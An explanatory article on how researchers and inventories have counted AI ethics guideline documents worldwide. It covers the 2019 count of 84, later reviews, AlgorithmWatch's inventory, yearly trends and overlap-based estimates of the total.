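# Counts of AI ethics principle and guideline documents worldwide

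## What an AI ethics guideline is and what a count has to decide

An AI ethics guideline is a published text in which an organisation sets out how people should build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments, charities, professional societies and intergovernmental bodies have issued several hundred of them, most since 2016. The texts collected for *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) range from a one-page code to policy strategies of over a hundred pages. The best-known count of guidelines, from 2019, came to 84, and others run from a few dozen to more than 400. The totals differ partly because new documents kept appearing between counts, but also because researchers disagreed about which documents to include.

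### Four examples

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics. The participants wrote five rules, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) reprinted them in *Principles of Robotics*. The rules address the people who design, build and use robots, on the ground that a robot is a tool and only a human can be responsible for what it does. Under one rule, it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a given robot. The drafters called the rules a living document, "not intended as hard-and-fast laws".

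The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* came out of a January 2017 conference of AI researchers and others. Five of the 23 principles cover research, thirteen cover ethics and values, and five cover longer-term issues such as superintelligence. One is that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. About 5,700 people have signed the principles, which are open to anyone who agrees with them.

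Google's principles of 7 June 2018 are rules the company set for itself. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that in April thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google then promised to refuse work "likely to cause overall harm", including work on many kinds of weapons and surveillance.

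The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research investment and changes in the labour market. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024, both times partly to address generative AI (systems that produce content).

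All four are soft law: rules or recommendations meant to guide conduct but without legal force. Legally binding rules, typically passed by a legislature, are called hard law. The OECD text looks the most like law of the four, but *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI*, a commentary on the revisions, points out that it is not legally binding. The same content can appear in more than one kind of text. British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporates the Principles of Robotics. The 2019 count of 84 includes the original five rules, but its criteria would exclude the standard.

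A guideline document is also distinct from a principle, which is a single value that the document names, such as transparency or privacy. The Principles of Robotics, the Asilomar list and the OECD Recommendation are three documents with 33 principles between them. The two units are easy to confuse when a figure is quoted without its label. *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) mentions a comparison by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that found 47 principles in six documents.

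Few of these texts are strictly codes of ethics, which set standards for the members of an organisation or profession, as the American Medical Association's code does for physicians. Many of the AI documents that Schiff and colleagues read have no defined audience, and many identify groups of issues as important without setting rules of behaviour.

### Who issues the documents, and why

Of the 88 documents in the 2020 collection by Schiff and colleagues, public bodies issued 50, companies 20, and non-governmental organisations 18. Many of the public documents are national AI strategies that include a substantial discussion of ethics. The issuers are mostly wealthy countries and large technology companies, along with a few big emerging economies such as China, India and Mexico.

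The same researchers proposed six motives for issuing such a text, two concerning ends, two means and two appearances. An organisation may want to benefit society and reduce harm, or to gain an economic or political advantage over others. It may use the document to plan internal changes, or to influence the outside world, especially regulation. It may also want to look responsible, whether or not it is, or to look like a leader in AI.

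Some of the strategies state this openly. Malta's refers to "strategic competitive advantage in the global economy". India lists the governments that had already published strategies and concludes that it must "take the plunge" to establish a leadership role, and Mexico expresses pride in being the first Latin American country to join an "elite club". As an example of an attempt to influence regulation, Schiff and colleagues cite Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), which argues that AI must mature before anyone can write rules to govern it.

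An organisation can have several of these motives at once. Google's principles, for example, responded to a revolt by its own staff and followed months of bad press, so they had a purpose both inside and outside the firm. The typology is partly a reply to critics who dismiss all such documents as ethics washing, meaning talk of ethics that serves to improve an organisation's image or fend off regulation. Its categories are useful terms for that debate but cannot settle it. Schiff and colleagues say they had no systematic method for inferring motives, and they give no figures for how common each one is. Still, some strategies cite one another, which suggests that some documents exist because others do, and that a rising count would partly measure imitation.

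### What a counter has to decide

Three projects show how much inclusion rules, the conditions a document must meet to count, can differ. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 documents. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) is a public list kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making. In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues built MapAIE, a collection of 436 documents cited in earlier studies and lists.

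| Decision | Jobin and colleagues | AlgorithmWatch | Gornet and colleagues (MapAIE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, German, French, Italian, Greek | No stated rule; some entries are in German or French | English only, no unofficial translations |
| Drafts and old versions | Some included | Some included | Excluded |
| Binding texts | No legislation or official standards | No adopted legislation; other binding policies allowed | No binding texts or standards |
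| Reports with some recommendations | Included, often with only the relevant part coded | Included | Included under a separate label |
| Closing date | 23 April 2019 | Last update April 2020 | None stated |

A count has to decide what to treat as a single item. Google appears once among the 84 documents counted by Jobin and colleagues, with its 2018 principles, but has four entries in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*. One of those is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was a committee, not a text. The inventory files it under binding agreements, although Schiff and colleagues report that Google quickly dropped it after public criticism of its membership. Counts also treat new versions differently. Jobin and colleagues counted *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE, twice, in its December 2017 version and its March 2019 edition,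 while MapAIE keeps only the latest version of a document. The inventory also contains plain duplicates, including an Internet Society policy paper listed under two spellings of the issuer's name and a paper on AI and gender listed under two different issuers. The entries for the OECD Recommendation and the G20 principles drawn from it are harder to judge. They share their substance, but two different groups of governments endorsed them, so whether to count them once or twice depends on whether the count is meant to measure texts or endorsements.

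**Language.** The 2019 study covered only the five languages its authors spoke, and they warn that their results may lean towards English. The MapAIE team accepted an even narrower range because it wanted to compare vocabulary across documents, and a translation can introduce the translator's assumptions. It therefore left out a Japanese government advisory board's report on AI and society, which Jobin and colleagues had counted in an unofficial English translation. Neither count shows much about how many guidelines exist in Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, since a country may have few entries because it wrote little or because it wrote in its own language.

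**Dates.** Schiff and colleagues accepted only documents published between 2016 and July 2019, a rule that alone excludes the Principles of Robotics. Sources can also disagree about when a document was published. AlgorithmWatch dates the Principles of Robotics to 2010, when the group drafted them, while Jobin and colleagues use 2011, when they went online. The Asilomar principles were public by 31 January 2017, when CSER (2017), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, described them, yet the Future of Life Institute's own page shows a publication date of 11 August. Such discrepancies hardly affect a total, but they can move a document from one year to another in a chart of growth.

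**Binding texts.** All three projects exclude legislation. AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons: it sorts its entries by how binding they are, which would be pointless for laws, and it sees little use in comparing a company's guidelines with the result of a legislative process. But it admits binding policies that are not statutes, so it lists Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a set of government instructions to federal departments. MapAIE's rule against binding documents would exclude the directive. The two projects thus disagree about what to study, since the directive is relevant to anyone who wants to know what governments have told officials to do with AI but falls outside a study of soft law.

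**Reports with recommendations.** Whether to count research reports that make recommendations probably affects the character of the list most. Jobin and colleagues accepted a text if it called itself a set of principles or guidelines, used prescriptive language such as "should" and "must", or expressed a commitment to some value. These criteria are broad enough to include some research reports. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, is mainly a study of how people might misuse AI and how to prevent it. It is among the 84 documents because of its four high-level recommendations, the only part that the reviewers coded. The 84 also include three annual reports (2016, 2017 and 2018) from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, mainly for their recommendations. AlgorithmWatch lists *The Malicious Use of Artificial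 Intelligence* as well, but only one of the AI Now reports.

There is a case for including mostly descriptive documents that make a few recommendations. A recommendation has the same force after a hundred pages of analysis, and the House of Lords report on AI, also among the 84, contains five principles for an AI code that would certainly count if they stood alone. But a reader who hears of 84 ethics guidelines probably imagines 84 texts like Google's or the OECD's. Gornet and colleagues made a sensible compromise by keeping such documents but labelling them "SPI", for study, policy or impact assessment, so that anyone who objects can remove them and recount.

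Counts also differ on whether to include journalism. The inventory includes a 2019 *New York Times* article, "Seeking Ground Rules for A.I.", classed as a recommendation from the private sector. The 2019 study excluded journalistic and blog articles, but its list includes a post from the blog of Unity Technologies, a software company. This is probably because the rule was aimed at commentary, and Unity used its blog to publish its official principles.

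Such rules have a large effect on the count. The MapAIE team began with 730 candidates. It could not get access to 53 of them, and it rejected 69 that were drafts or not in English, 98 that did not deal with AI ethics, and 74 that were not prescriptive. Applying even careful rules takes judgement. When three of the team's four annotators independently rechecked a tenth of the candidates, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement, but it leaves individual texts open to dispute. Schiff and colleagues, with different rules, kept 112 of 224 documents, 24 more than their earlier paper had reported for the same period.

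There are three kinds of evidence on these documents. In coded reviews, researchers search for documents by a stated method, read each one and label its contents. Inventories are lists that organisations keep, often built from submissions. The third kind is studies of whether anyone enforces the documents or acts differently because of them. The coded reviews come first because the figure of 84 is from one of them.

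## Reviews that read and coded each document

### How the 2019 search reached 84

Jobin and colleagues at ETH Zurich had no database of AI guidelines to search, because organisations put these texts on their own websites and scholarly indexes do not cover them. The team collected the guidelines in five steps, using a search protocol adapted from health research.

The search began with four web pages that listed AI principles or policies. Of the 68 candidates on those pages, 30 met the inclusion criteria, and 27 remained after the team removed duplicates. The team then searched Google for six phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical artificial intelligence", after logging out and erasing all cookies so that past searches would not affect the results. The first 30 results for each phrase led to 13 more documents, three of them through articles that mentioned AI principles. The team found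 another 15 in results 31 to 200 for each phrase, a further 1,020 links, and 17 through references in the documents already collected, for a total of 72. The team kept looking for new releases while analysing the texts and had added 12 by 23 April 2019, bringing the total to 84.

More than half of the documents therefore came from web lists or reference lists that others had compiled. Before the final monitoring period, a guideline that nobody had listed or cited could be included only if it ranked in Google's top 200 results for one of six English phrases. The team accepted documents in five languages, but only two of the 84 are listed under non-English titles, one French and one Italian. The true number in April 2019 was probably higher, especially for documents in languages other than English.

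### What the 84 documents contain and who issued them

One researcher attached a short label, or code, to every relevant passage, without working from a fixed list. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then used the literature on ethics to sort those codes into thirteen categories, and merged two of these into others with a similar meaning, which left eleven. The article gives no figure for how often the two researchers agreed.

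Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and beneficence (doing good) in 41. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. Each figure is the number of documents that refer to the principle, whether briefly or at length.

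No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. On that basis, Jobin and colleagues reported an emerging "global convergence" around these five. The count depends on the cut-off, since beneficence would also have qualified if two more of the 84 documents had included it.

Most of the texts (88%) were released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions issued nine, intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight, and non-profit organisations and professional or scientific societies seven each. Alliances of companies issued four. The other 12 include one from a federation of trade unions, one from a political party, and four that the team could not classify. Issuers addressed 24 documents to their own members or staff, and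 13 documents do not specify an audience.

The United States produced 21 documents and the United Kingdom 13, together 40% of the total. Japan produced four, and Germany, France and Finland three each. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The preprint counts 20 documents for the United States and 14 for the United Kingdom because it lists the Information Accountability Foundation's *Unified Ethical Frame for Big Data Analysis* as British, while the published article lists it as American. The article counts 19 documents for the European Union, six from EU institutions and 13 from member states, but this excludes the United Kingdom, which was still a member in April 2019. Including the British documents would bring the EU total to 32, 11 more than the United States.

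### Later reviews

Ienca and Vayena (2020) repeated the exercise a year later in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. They started from four existing collections, including their own earlier study. They added Spanish and Dutch to the accepted languages, checked the websites of 45 leading AI companies, and left out documents from intergovernmental organisations. This gave them 116 documents. They sorted the contents into the same eleven categories, and the share of documents mentioning each one changed little. The largest change was in privacy, which rose from 56% to 64%. Beneficence appeared in exactly half of the documents, again just short of the cut-off.

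Jessica Fjeld, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had been collecting AI principles since early 2018 and kept noticing the same vocabulary (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). To find out how similar the principles really were, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They excluded texts that only described AI or that dealt with a single application, such as facial recognition. They identified 47 principles and grouped them into eight themes. One theme, fairness and non-discrimination, appeared in all 36 documents.

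Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) argued in *Worldwide AI ethics* that a study of global agreement should include as many viewpoints as possible rather than choose documents by prominence. They combined AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which then had 167 entries, with a second public list of 90, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. This gave them 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. Each team member read a share of the documents and looked for principles from a starting list based on earlier reviews. One member then rechecked the whole collection, and the team revised the list to 17 principles. A principle got its own category only if it occurred more than ten times and fit into no other category. The team also published its data, and says none of the earlier reviews had published theirs in a form that would let others replicate the work.

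| Review | Documents | Five most frequent principles |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency 87%, justice and fairness 81%, non-maleficence 71%, responsibility 71%, privacy 56% |
| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | Transparency 87%, justice and fairness 84%, non-maleficence 72%, responsibility 68%, privacy 64% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Fairness and non-discrimination 100%, privacy 97%, accountability 97%, transparency 94%, safety and security 81% |
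| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Transparency (the most cited), reliability, safety and trustworthiness (78%), fairness, privacy, accountability |

The geographic spread of the documents changed little as the collections grew. Of the 200 documents, 58 came from the United States, 24 from the United Kingdom and 20 from Germany. China and Canada had 11 each, Latin America had seven in total, and India and Africa had one each. Ienca and Vayena found documents from China, Russia and Mexico, which the 2019 study had lacked, but still none from an individual African or South American country. The spread was similar in a narrower search, *AI Through Ethical Lenses* (2024), which covers eight guidelines for AI in healthcare, two from intergovernmental organisations and the rest from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

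Corrêa and colleagues doubt that this reflects where people care about AI ethics. China published about 102,000 AI papers in 2019 and the United States about 74,000, yet their collection has less than a fifth as many guidelines from China as from the United States. They suspect that their own language limits and the lack of representative databases skewed the collection. A review of guidelines also misses other signs of interest, such as the data protection laws in 17 of the African Union's 55 members and published research on AI ethics in Africa.

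Different kinds of issuer also stress different principles. In the collection of 200, the most common principle was transparency among governments (89.5%), reliability among companies (87.5%) and fairness among civil society groups (88.2%). In another review, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, companies mentioned privacy and security much less than other issuers did, and governments mentioned accountability much less. Fjeld and colleagues found references to human rights in 88% of company documents and 46% of government documents, but they read only eight company documents and 13 from governments, so that gap may not hold more widely.

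### How far the documents agree

The claim of convergence depends heavily on how the reviewers drew their categories. In the 2019 study, "justice and fairness" covers equality, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, consistency, redress, the ability to challenge a decision, and the distribution of benefits. A company's promise of an accessible product and a regulator's call for a right of appeal therefore both count toward the total of 68. "Non-maleficence" likewise includes security, safety, protection and prevention, so a routine promise to keep systems secure would count toward it. This may explain part of its lead over beneficence. Jobin and colleagues read that lead as a sign that issuers care more about preventing harm than about doing good.

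The three categories with the longest lists of terms (justice and fairness, non-maleficence, and transparency) are all among the four most frequent. The longer lists may not have caused the higher counts, because the coders took their terms from the documents, and a topic that many documents discuss would collect more terms. Responsibility also appeared in 60 documents with only four terms. Still, a different grouping can change the ranking a great deal. Trust was its own category in the 2019 study and appeared in a third of the documents. Corrêa and colleagues combined trustworthiness with reliability, safety and security, and the combined principle appeared in 78%. They also made diversity, inclusion and accessibility a separate principle from fairness, and found it in only 41.6% of the British documents.

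The percentages also depend on which documents a review includes. Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in the 2019 study and 97% of those in the Harvard one. A review of 21 documents by Thilo Hagendorff, which Corrêa and colleagues describe, found that accountability, privacy and justice each appeared in 77% and transparency in 68%. The Harvard figure for privacy is probably higher partly because the team chose well-known statements of general principles, which tend to mention every standard topic. The 2019 study's 84 documents include specialised texts and reports of which the coders read only the recommendations, so privacy was less likely to come up in many of them. Each percentage describes its own set of documents, so it makes little sense to quote one as the share of all AI guidelines that mention privacy.

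A more serious objection is that documents can use the same word to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues make this point in the same abstract that reports convergence. They found that the documents diverge on all eleven principles in how each is interpreted, why it is considered important, which issues, domains or actors it applies to, and how it should be put into practice.

The documents differ in all four ways on transparency, the most common principle. Some take it to mean that experts should be able to understand how an algorithm reached its output, while others take it to mean that organisations should be open about their use of data and their conflicts of interest. The usual reason for wanting transparency is to reduce harm, but some documents cite legal reasons, public trust or democracy. Where they apply it also varies, from the use of data to automated decisions and people's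 interactions with AI. To achieve it, they call for organisations to disclose information ranging from source code to a system's limitations to the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, whereas companies mostly suggest technical solutions.

Similar-sounding definitions can impose different duties. In a preprint version of their study, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) compare a framework from the Chinese company Tencent with a guide from the consultancy PwC. Tencent calls for audits and gives individuals a right to know about a system's purpose, limits and impact. PwC mentions neither audits nor rights but asks for explanations suited to each audience, from regulators to consumers. A reviewer would reasonably put both under transparency, although a company could comply with one and not the other.

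Some of the documents contradict each other. The British *Principles of Robotics* assign responsibility to humans alone, while *The Ethics of Code* (2017), from the software company Sage, would hold AI itself accountable in a human-like manner. The 2019 study includes both among its 84 documents and discusses both under responsibility. Its trust category also includes a French text on the ethics of robotics research that warns against trusting AI too much. The totals therefore measure how many documents raise a subject, not how many agree about it.

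Shared principles also do not settle what to do when two of them conflict, so two organisations could endorse both and make opposite decisions. In an example from Jobin and colleagues, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to make a system fairer, while respect for privacy may require giving people more control over their data, including the power to withhold it.

The claim of convergence still has some support. Broad categories do not guarantee high totals, and the review found attention spread unevenly across the eleven principles. Sustainability covered the environment, energy and resources but appeared in only 17% of the documents, and solidarity, which included social security and cohesion, appeared in 7%. Companies and governments, which have different interests, contributed almost equally to the 2019 collection. In the collection of 200, the five leading principles were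 the same in North America and Europe. Asia differed only in having beneficence and non-maleficence, which that study treats as one principle, in fifth place and accountability in sixth.

The similarity between the reviews is weaker support than it looks, because they share many documents, Ienca and Vayena reused the categories from the 2019 review, and Corrêa and colleagues began with a list of principles from earlier reviews. Ienca and Vayena also report that privacy and justice varied least between Council of Europe members and other countries, but they based that comparison on a software keyword search that counted a theme as present after a single match. Such a search can show a shared vocabulary but is weak evidence of shared views.

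The issuers, most of them in wealthy countries, seem to largely agree on which subjects an AI guideline should cover. That agreement has some practical value. Ienca and Vayena treat the five leading principles as priorities for legislators, but say that policymakers must first clarify what each one means. Calling the agreement "global" is harder to defend, because in 2019 two countries supplied 34 of the 84 documents and two continents had none of their own.

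## Inventories, their overlap and the trend over time

### AlgorithmWatch's inventory

An inventory can keep growing for as long as someone maintains it, unlike a coded review, which stops collecting on a certain date. According to Corrêa and colleagues, AlgorithmWatch put its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* online in April 2019, the same month Jobin and colleagues stopped adding documents. AlgorithmWatch called the list a starting point in the accompanying notice, *Launch of our ‘AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory’*. It assumed that it had missed many guidelines because its staff could not read them or the issuers had not announced them widely, and asked readers to send in more.

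A year later, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported more than 160 entries, with roughly equal numbers from companies, governments and civil society. The list was last updated that same month. The project had no funding of its own, and an attempt to have volunteers maintain the list failed. In April 2024, after five years, AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions and left the list online as an archive that covers only the first of those years.

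Even the size of the inventory is uncertain. The front page gives 167 and the "About" page 173, while the archived list has about 157 entries. Gornet and colleagues worked with 159. AlgorithmWatch does not explain the differences. A few documents are listed more than once, including the Internet Society's policy paper and the French AI strategy of 2018, which appears as both "Mission Villani" and "French Strategy for Artifical Intelligence". These errors change the total by about a tenth at most, so they matter less than what the list leaves out.

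The contents partly reflect where the compilers work. AlgorithmWatch is based in Berlin, and its inventory includes 17 German documents, whereas Jobin and colleagues found three. Both teams could read German. Later publication explains only part of the gap, since at least seven of the 17 came out before 2019. These seven include guidelines on big data from the industry association Bitkom (2015) and a paper on algorithmic decisions from the federation of consumer advice centres (2017). Different inclusion rules may account for some of these, since a text about big data is not necessarily about AI. But a German organisation is also likely to know of documents that a web search for English phrases would miss. An organisation in São Paulo or Nairobi would probably also have found local texts. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the inventory has no documents from Latin America and only two from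 southern Africa and South Asia.

### Documents per year

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), part of Stanford University's annual collection of AI statistics, charts 117 new documents by year from 2015 to 2020. The data came from *Dynamics of AI Principles*, an online map of documents that the AI Ethics Lab created in February 2020. Europe and Central Asia produced 52 of the documents, North America 41, and East Asia and the Pacific 14. The other ten came from the rest of the world and from global bodies. Private companies issued more than any other type of organisation, although research and professional organisations were among the first to publish.

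The Lab's yearly totals appear to be 2, 2, 17, 45, 28 and 23. The table compares them with a tally of the dates in AlgorithmWatch's archived list.

| Year | AI Ethics Lab | AlgorithmWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Not covered | 5 |
| 2015 | 2 | 2 |
| 2016 | 2 | 4 |
| 2017 | 17 | 24 |
| 2018 | 45 | 47 |
| 2019 | 28 | 45 |
| 2020 | 23 | 8 (to April) |
| No date | None | 22 |

Both lists show a steep rise in 2017 and 2018. Corrêa and colleagues' collection of 200 documents shows the same pattern, with 61 from 2018 and 129 from 2017 to 2019. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they took much of their material from AlgorithmWatch. Still, the rise is probably too large for differences in method to explain.

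Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a run of scandals may have caused the boom. In 2016 journalists reported on COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. The only evidence Corrêa and colleagues offer is that the timing fits, and imitation among issuers would produce a similar curve.

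It is less clear whether the number of new documents fell after 2018. The Lab's data show a drop of more than a third in 2019, whereas AlgorithmWatch's data show almost no drop, and AlgorithmWatch wrote of an increase in 2019 and 2020.

Some of the disagreement comes from wrong dates in AlgorithmWatch's list and from the way the list was compiled. At least three of its 2019 entries are older. Microsoft's *The Future Computed* came out in 2018, the second version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in December 2017, and a statement from Canada's National Research Council has "2017" in its title. Eight of the 2019 entries are German, compared with three for 2018. AlgorithmWatch also began asking for submissions in April 2019, and organisations were probably more likely to submit a guideline they had just published than one from two years earlier. Without the German entries, and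 with the three dates corrected, the inventory would have 45 documents for 2018 and 34 for 2019, a smaller fall than in the Lab's data. The 22 undated entries could shift this comparison in either direction.

The Lab's figures have the opposite weakness, because a collection assembled after the fact is usually least complete for the most recent years. The team started in 2020 and had to find most of the documents retrospectively. A text from 2018 had had two years to appear in other people's lists and articles by then, but one from late 2020 had had only weeks. The team did keep adding documents during the project. *Dynamics of AI Principles* (Usta, Al-Qutub and Kartoz, 2020), a guide to the map, put the total at about 100 in May 2020, so the Lab added some 17 documents over the following months.

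There is also reason to expect a real decline among the largest issuers. According to the AI Index, 2018 was the peak year for technology companies, including IBM, Google and Facebook, and for several British, EU and Australian government agencies. A company that has published its principles can revise or apply them, but it has little need for a second set. In the collection of 200, most institutions have no more than two documents, apart from a few such as IBM with five and Microsoft with four. Once the best-known organisations had published, new documents had to come mostly from smaller or later issuers, which English-language compilers are more likely to overlook. Some slowdown after 2018 therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown, and the total number of documents would still have grown.

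The most common principles also changed over the same years. In the documents that Corrêa and colleagues read, fairness, reliability and dignity ranked highest in 2014, when transparency was not among the top ten. Accountability led in 2017 and transparency in 2018. The early rankings probably mean little because so few documents existed, and AlgorithmWatch lists only three from 2014. Corrêa and colleagues' slightly cynical explanation for the later change is that researchers already had some techniques for making AI systems easier to interpret, and it is easier to express concern about a problem one has some idea how to solve.

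Even the counts in two editions of the AI Index do not show a trend, because different organisations compiled the lists under different rules. For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), the consultancy PwC examined 110 documents and judged that only 59 set out principles. The others were mostly reviews or recommendations. The figure in the 2021 edition was 117, but the difference does not show that the number of documents doubled in two years.

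### Larger lists and what they have in common

The largest list in this field is *Datavisualisation of AI initiatives* by the Council of Europe, which also commissioned the review by Ienca and Vayena. The list covers more than 450 documents from governments, companies, international organisations and others. Gornet and colleagues found 595 documents in it.

Most of these are not ethics guidelines, because the list accepts almost any document about AI policy. Of the 57 entries for 2022, 37 are reports or studies, including a European Parliament study of AI in fisheries and an Ipsos opinion poll. Only three are labelled as principles, guidelines or charters. The number of entries for a year is therefore a poor measure of how many guidelines came out that year. The Council of Europe also appears near the top of its own list, as one of the most productive international organisations. That may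 well be accurate, but its secretariat is also less likely to miss its own publications than those of other organisations.

MapAIE, which Gornet and colleagues published in 2024, is mostly a filtered version of earlier lists of guidelines, and 360 of its 436 documents are also in the Council of Europe's list. The team knew of other guidelines but left out any that earlier studies had not considered, because it wanted to test those studies' findings on comparable material. MapAIE therefore can't be used to identify documents that all the earlier studies missed. The team acknowledges that MapAIE inherits the geographic bias of its sources, and it declined to draw conclusions about where documents come from.

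The count rose from 84 documents in 2019 to 436 in 2024. Some of the increase must reflect new publications, but much of it comes from pooling lists with broader inclusion rules, so the two counts don't show that the number of documents grew fivefold. Gornet and colleagues left the study of change over time to later work.

The MapAIE team also published a table of how many documents each pair of earlier collections shares. In principle, such overlaps can show how many documents no list contains. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later they catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, then the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. For two lists with n₁ and n₂ documents, of which m appear in both, the whole population would be about

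N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

This holds only if the two lists are independent samples of the same population. As an illustration, the estimates below apply the formula to the overlap table from Gornet and colleagues, who did not make these estimates themselves. The table has 83 documents for Jobin and colleagues and 37 for Fjeld and colleagues, and each count differs from the published total by one.

| Lists compared | Sizes | In both | Implied total |
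|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, Hagendorff | 83 and 21 | 18 | 97 |
| Jobin and colleagues, Fjeld and colleagues | 83 and 37 | 20 | 154 |
| Jobin and colleagues, AlgorithmWatch | 83 and 159 | 74 | 178 |
| Jobin and colleagues, Council of Europe | 83 and 595 | 69 | 716 |

The highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest, even though all the estimates share one of their two lists. Neither assumption holds, and the two failures bias the estimate in opposite directions.

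The lists are not independent. Jobin and colleagues began with other people's online lists of guidelines, and later compilers could use theirs. Thilo Hagendorff and the Harvard team both looked for prominent documents, and a famous text such as the Asilomar principles is likely to appear in any collection. The overlap is therefore larger than it would be by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The effect is clearest in Hagendorff's list, where 18 of the 21 documents are among the 83.

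The lists also sample different populations. The Council of Europe's list contains 69 of the 83 documents, or 83%, so the formula treats its 595 entries as 83% of the total, which gives 716. But the 595 include studies, policy papers and laws that Jobin and colleagues would have rejected, along with texts published after they had finished. At best, 716 estimates the number of AI policy documents of all kinds. Differences in the lists' inclusion rules and dates reduce the overlap, which raises the estimate.

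For these reasons, the range from 97 to 716 is not a margin of error around a true number. Nor can the four results usefully be averaged, because nobody knows how large each error is. A minimum is easier to defend. Even allowing for some disputed judgements, at least 400 or so documents satisfy MapAIE's rules, which cover only final texts in English that an earlier study or list had already included. The real total by 2024 was therefore higher, especially if other languages are counted, but its size cannot be estimated from the overlaps.

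### Since 2020

A search in late 2026 found no worldwide count of guideline documents newer than MapAIE's. The AI Index did not continue its 2021 chart in the next edition. The corresponding chapter, Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2022), charts research conference papers and measures of bias in AI systems.

Organisations have continued to publish guidance. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI systems in public services, analyses 37 documents from the United Kingdom and the EU. They include the European Commission's 2023 rules for its own staff on using generative AI tools, the British government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) and the Commission's 2026 guidelines on transparency obligations. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines 13 documents that international bodies issued between January 2018 and August 2025, eight of them from the EU. Neither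 collection is large or broad enough to show whether the yearly number of new documents has risen or fallen.

These documents would raise new problems for anyone who repeated the count. Several explain how to comply with a law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), for example, interpret the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Like the guidelines of 2018, such documents set out how organisations should use AI, but the duties come from legislation rather than the issuer's own values. The inclusion rules of 2019 excluded laws but did not address official guides to them. Staff rules on generative AI are also a problem, because any employer can write them and a count that included them all could run to many thousands.

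Researchers and international organisations now also count AI strategies, laws and policies. According to the AI Index, Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had published one by December 2020. Citing the index's 2022 edition, Corrêa and colleagues report that the number of AI-related bills that became law rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The OECD's Policy Navigator is a database of AI initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its entries for the Council of Europe include a method for assessing the risks of AI systems and an international treaty.

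Legislation has increased, and Corrêa and colleagues also see growing interest in binding rules, but these figures do not show that guidelines peaked in 2018 and laws then replaced them. The count of laws rose from a very low base. The count of guidelines became unreliable at about the time the replacement would have begun, because AlgorithmWatch stopped updating its inventory in April 2020 and the AI Ethics Lab's published figures end that December. Some of the new laws have also led to new guidelines, as the AI Act did, so an increase in one may bring an increase in the other.

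## Whether the documents are enforced or change conduct

### How many documents have an enforcement mechanism

A count of guidelines cannot show whether anyone follows them. AlgorithmWatch partly addressed this question by sorting the guidelines in its inventory according to whether the issuer had some way to enforce them. The table lists its three categories, with the number of entries in each taken from *Ethical Frameworks* (2022), a blog post on the website of netidee, an Austrian funding programme.

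| Category | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | The issuer can punish breaches, or has a board or ombudsperson who can at least question its decisions | 8 |
| Voluntary commitment | The issuer agrees to clear rules but names no consequence for breaking them | 44 |
| Recommendation | The document addresses others, or demands something the issuer cannot do itself | 115 |

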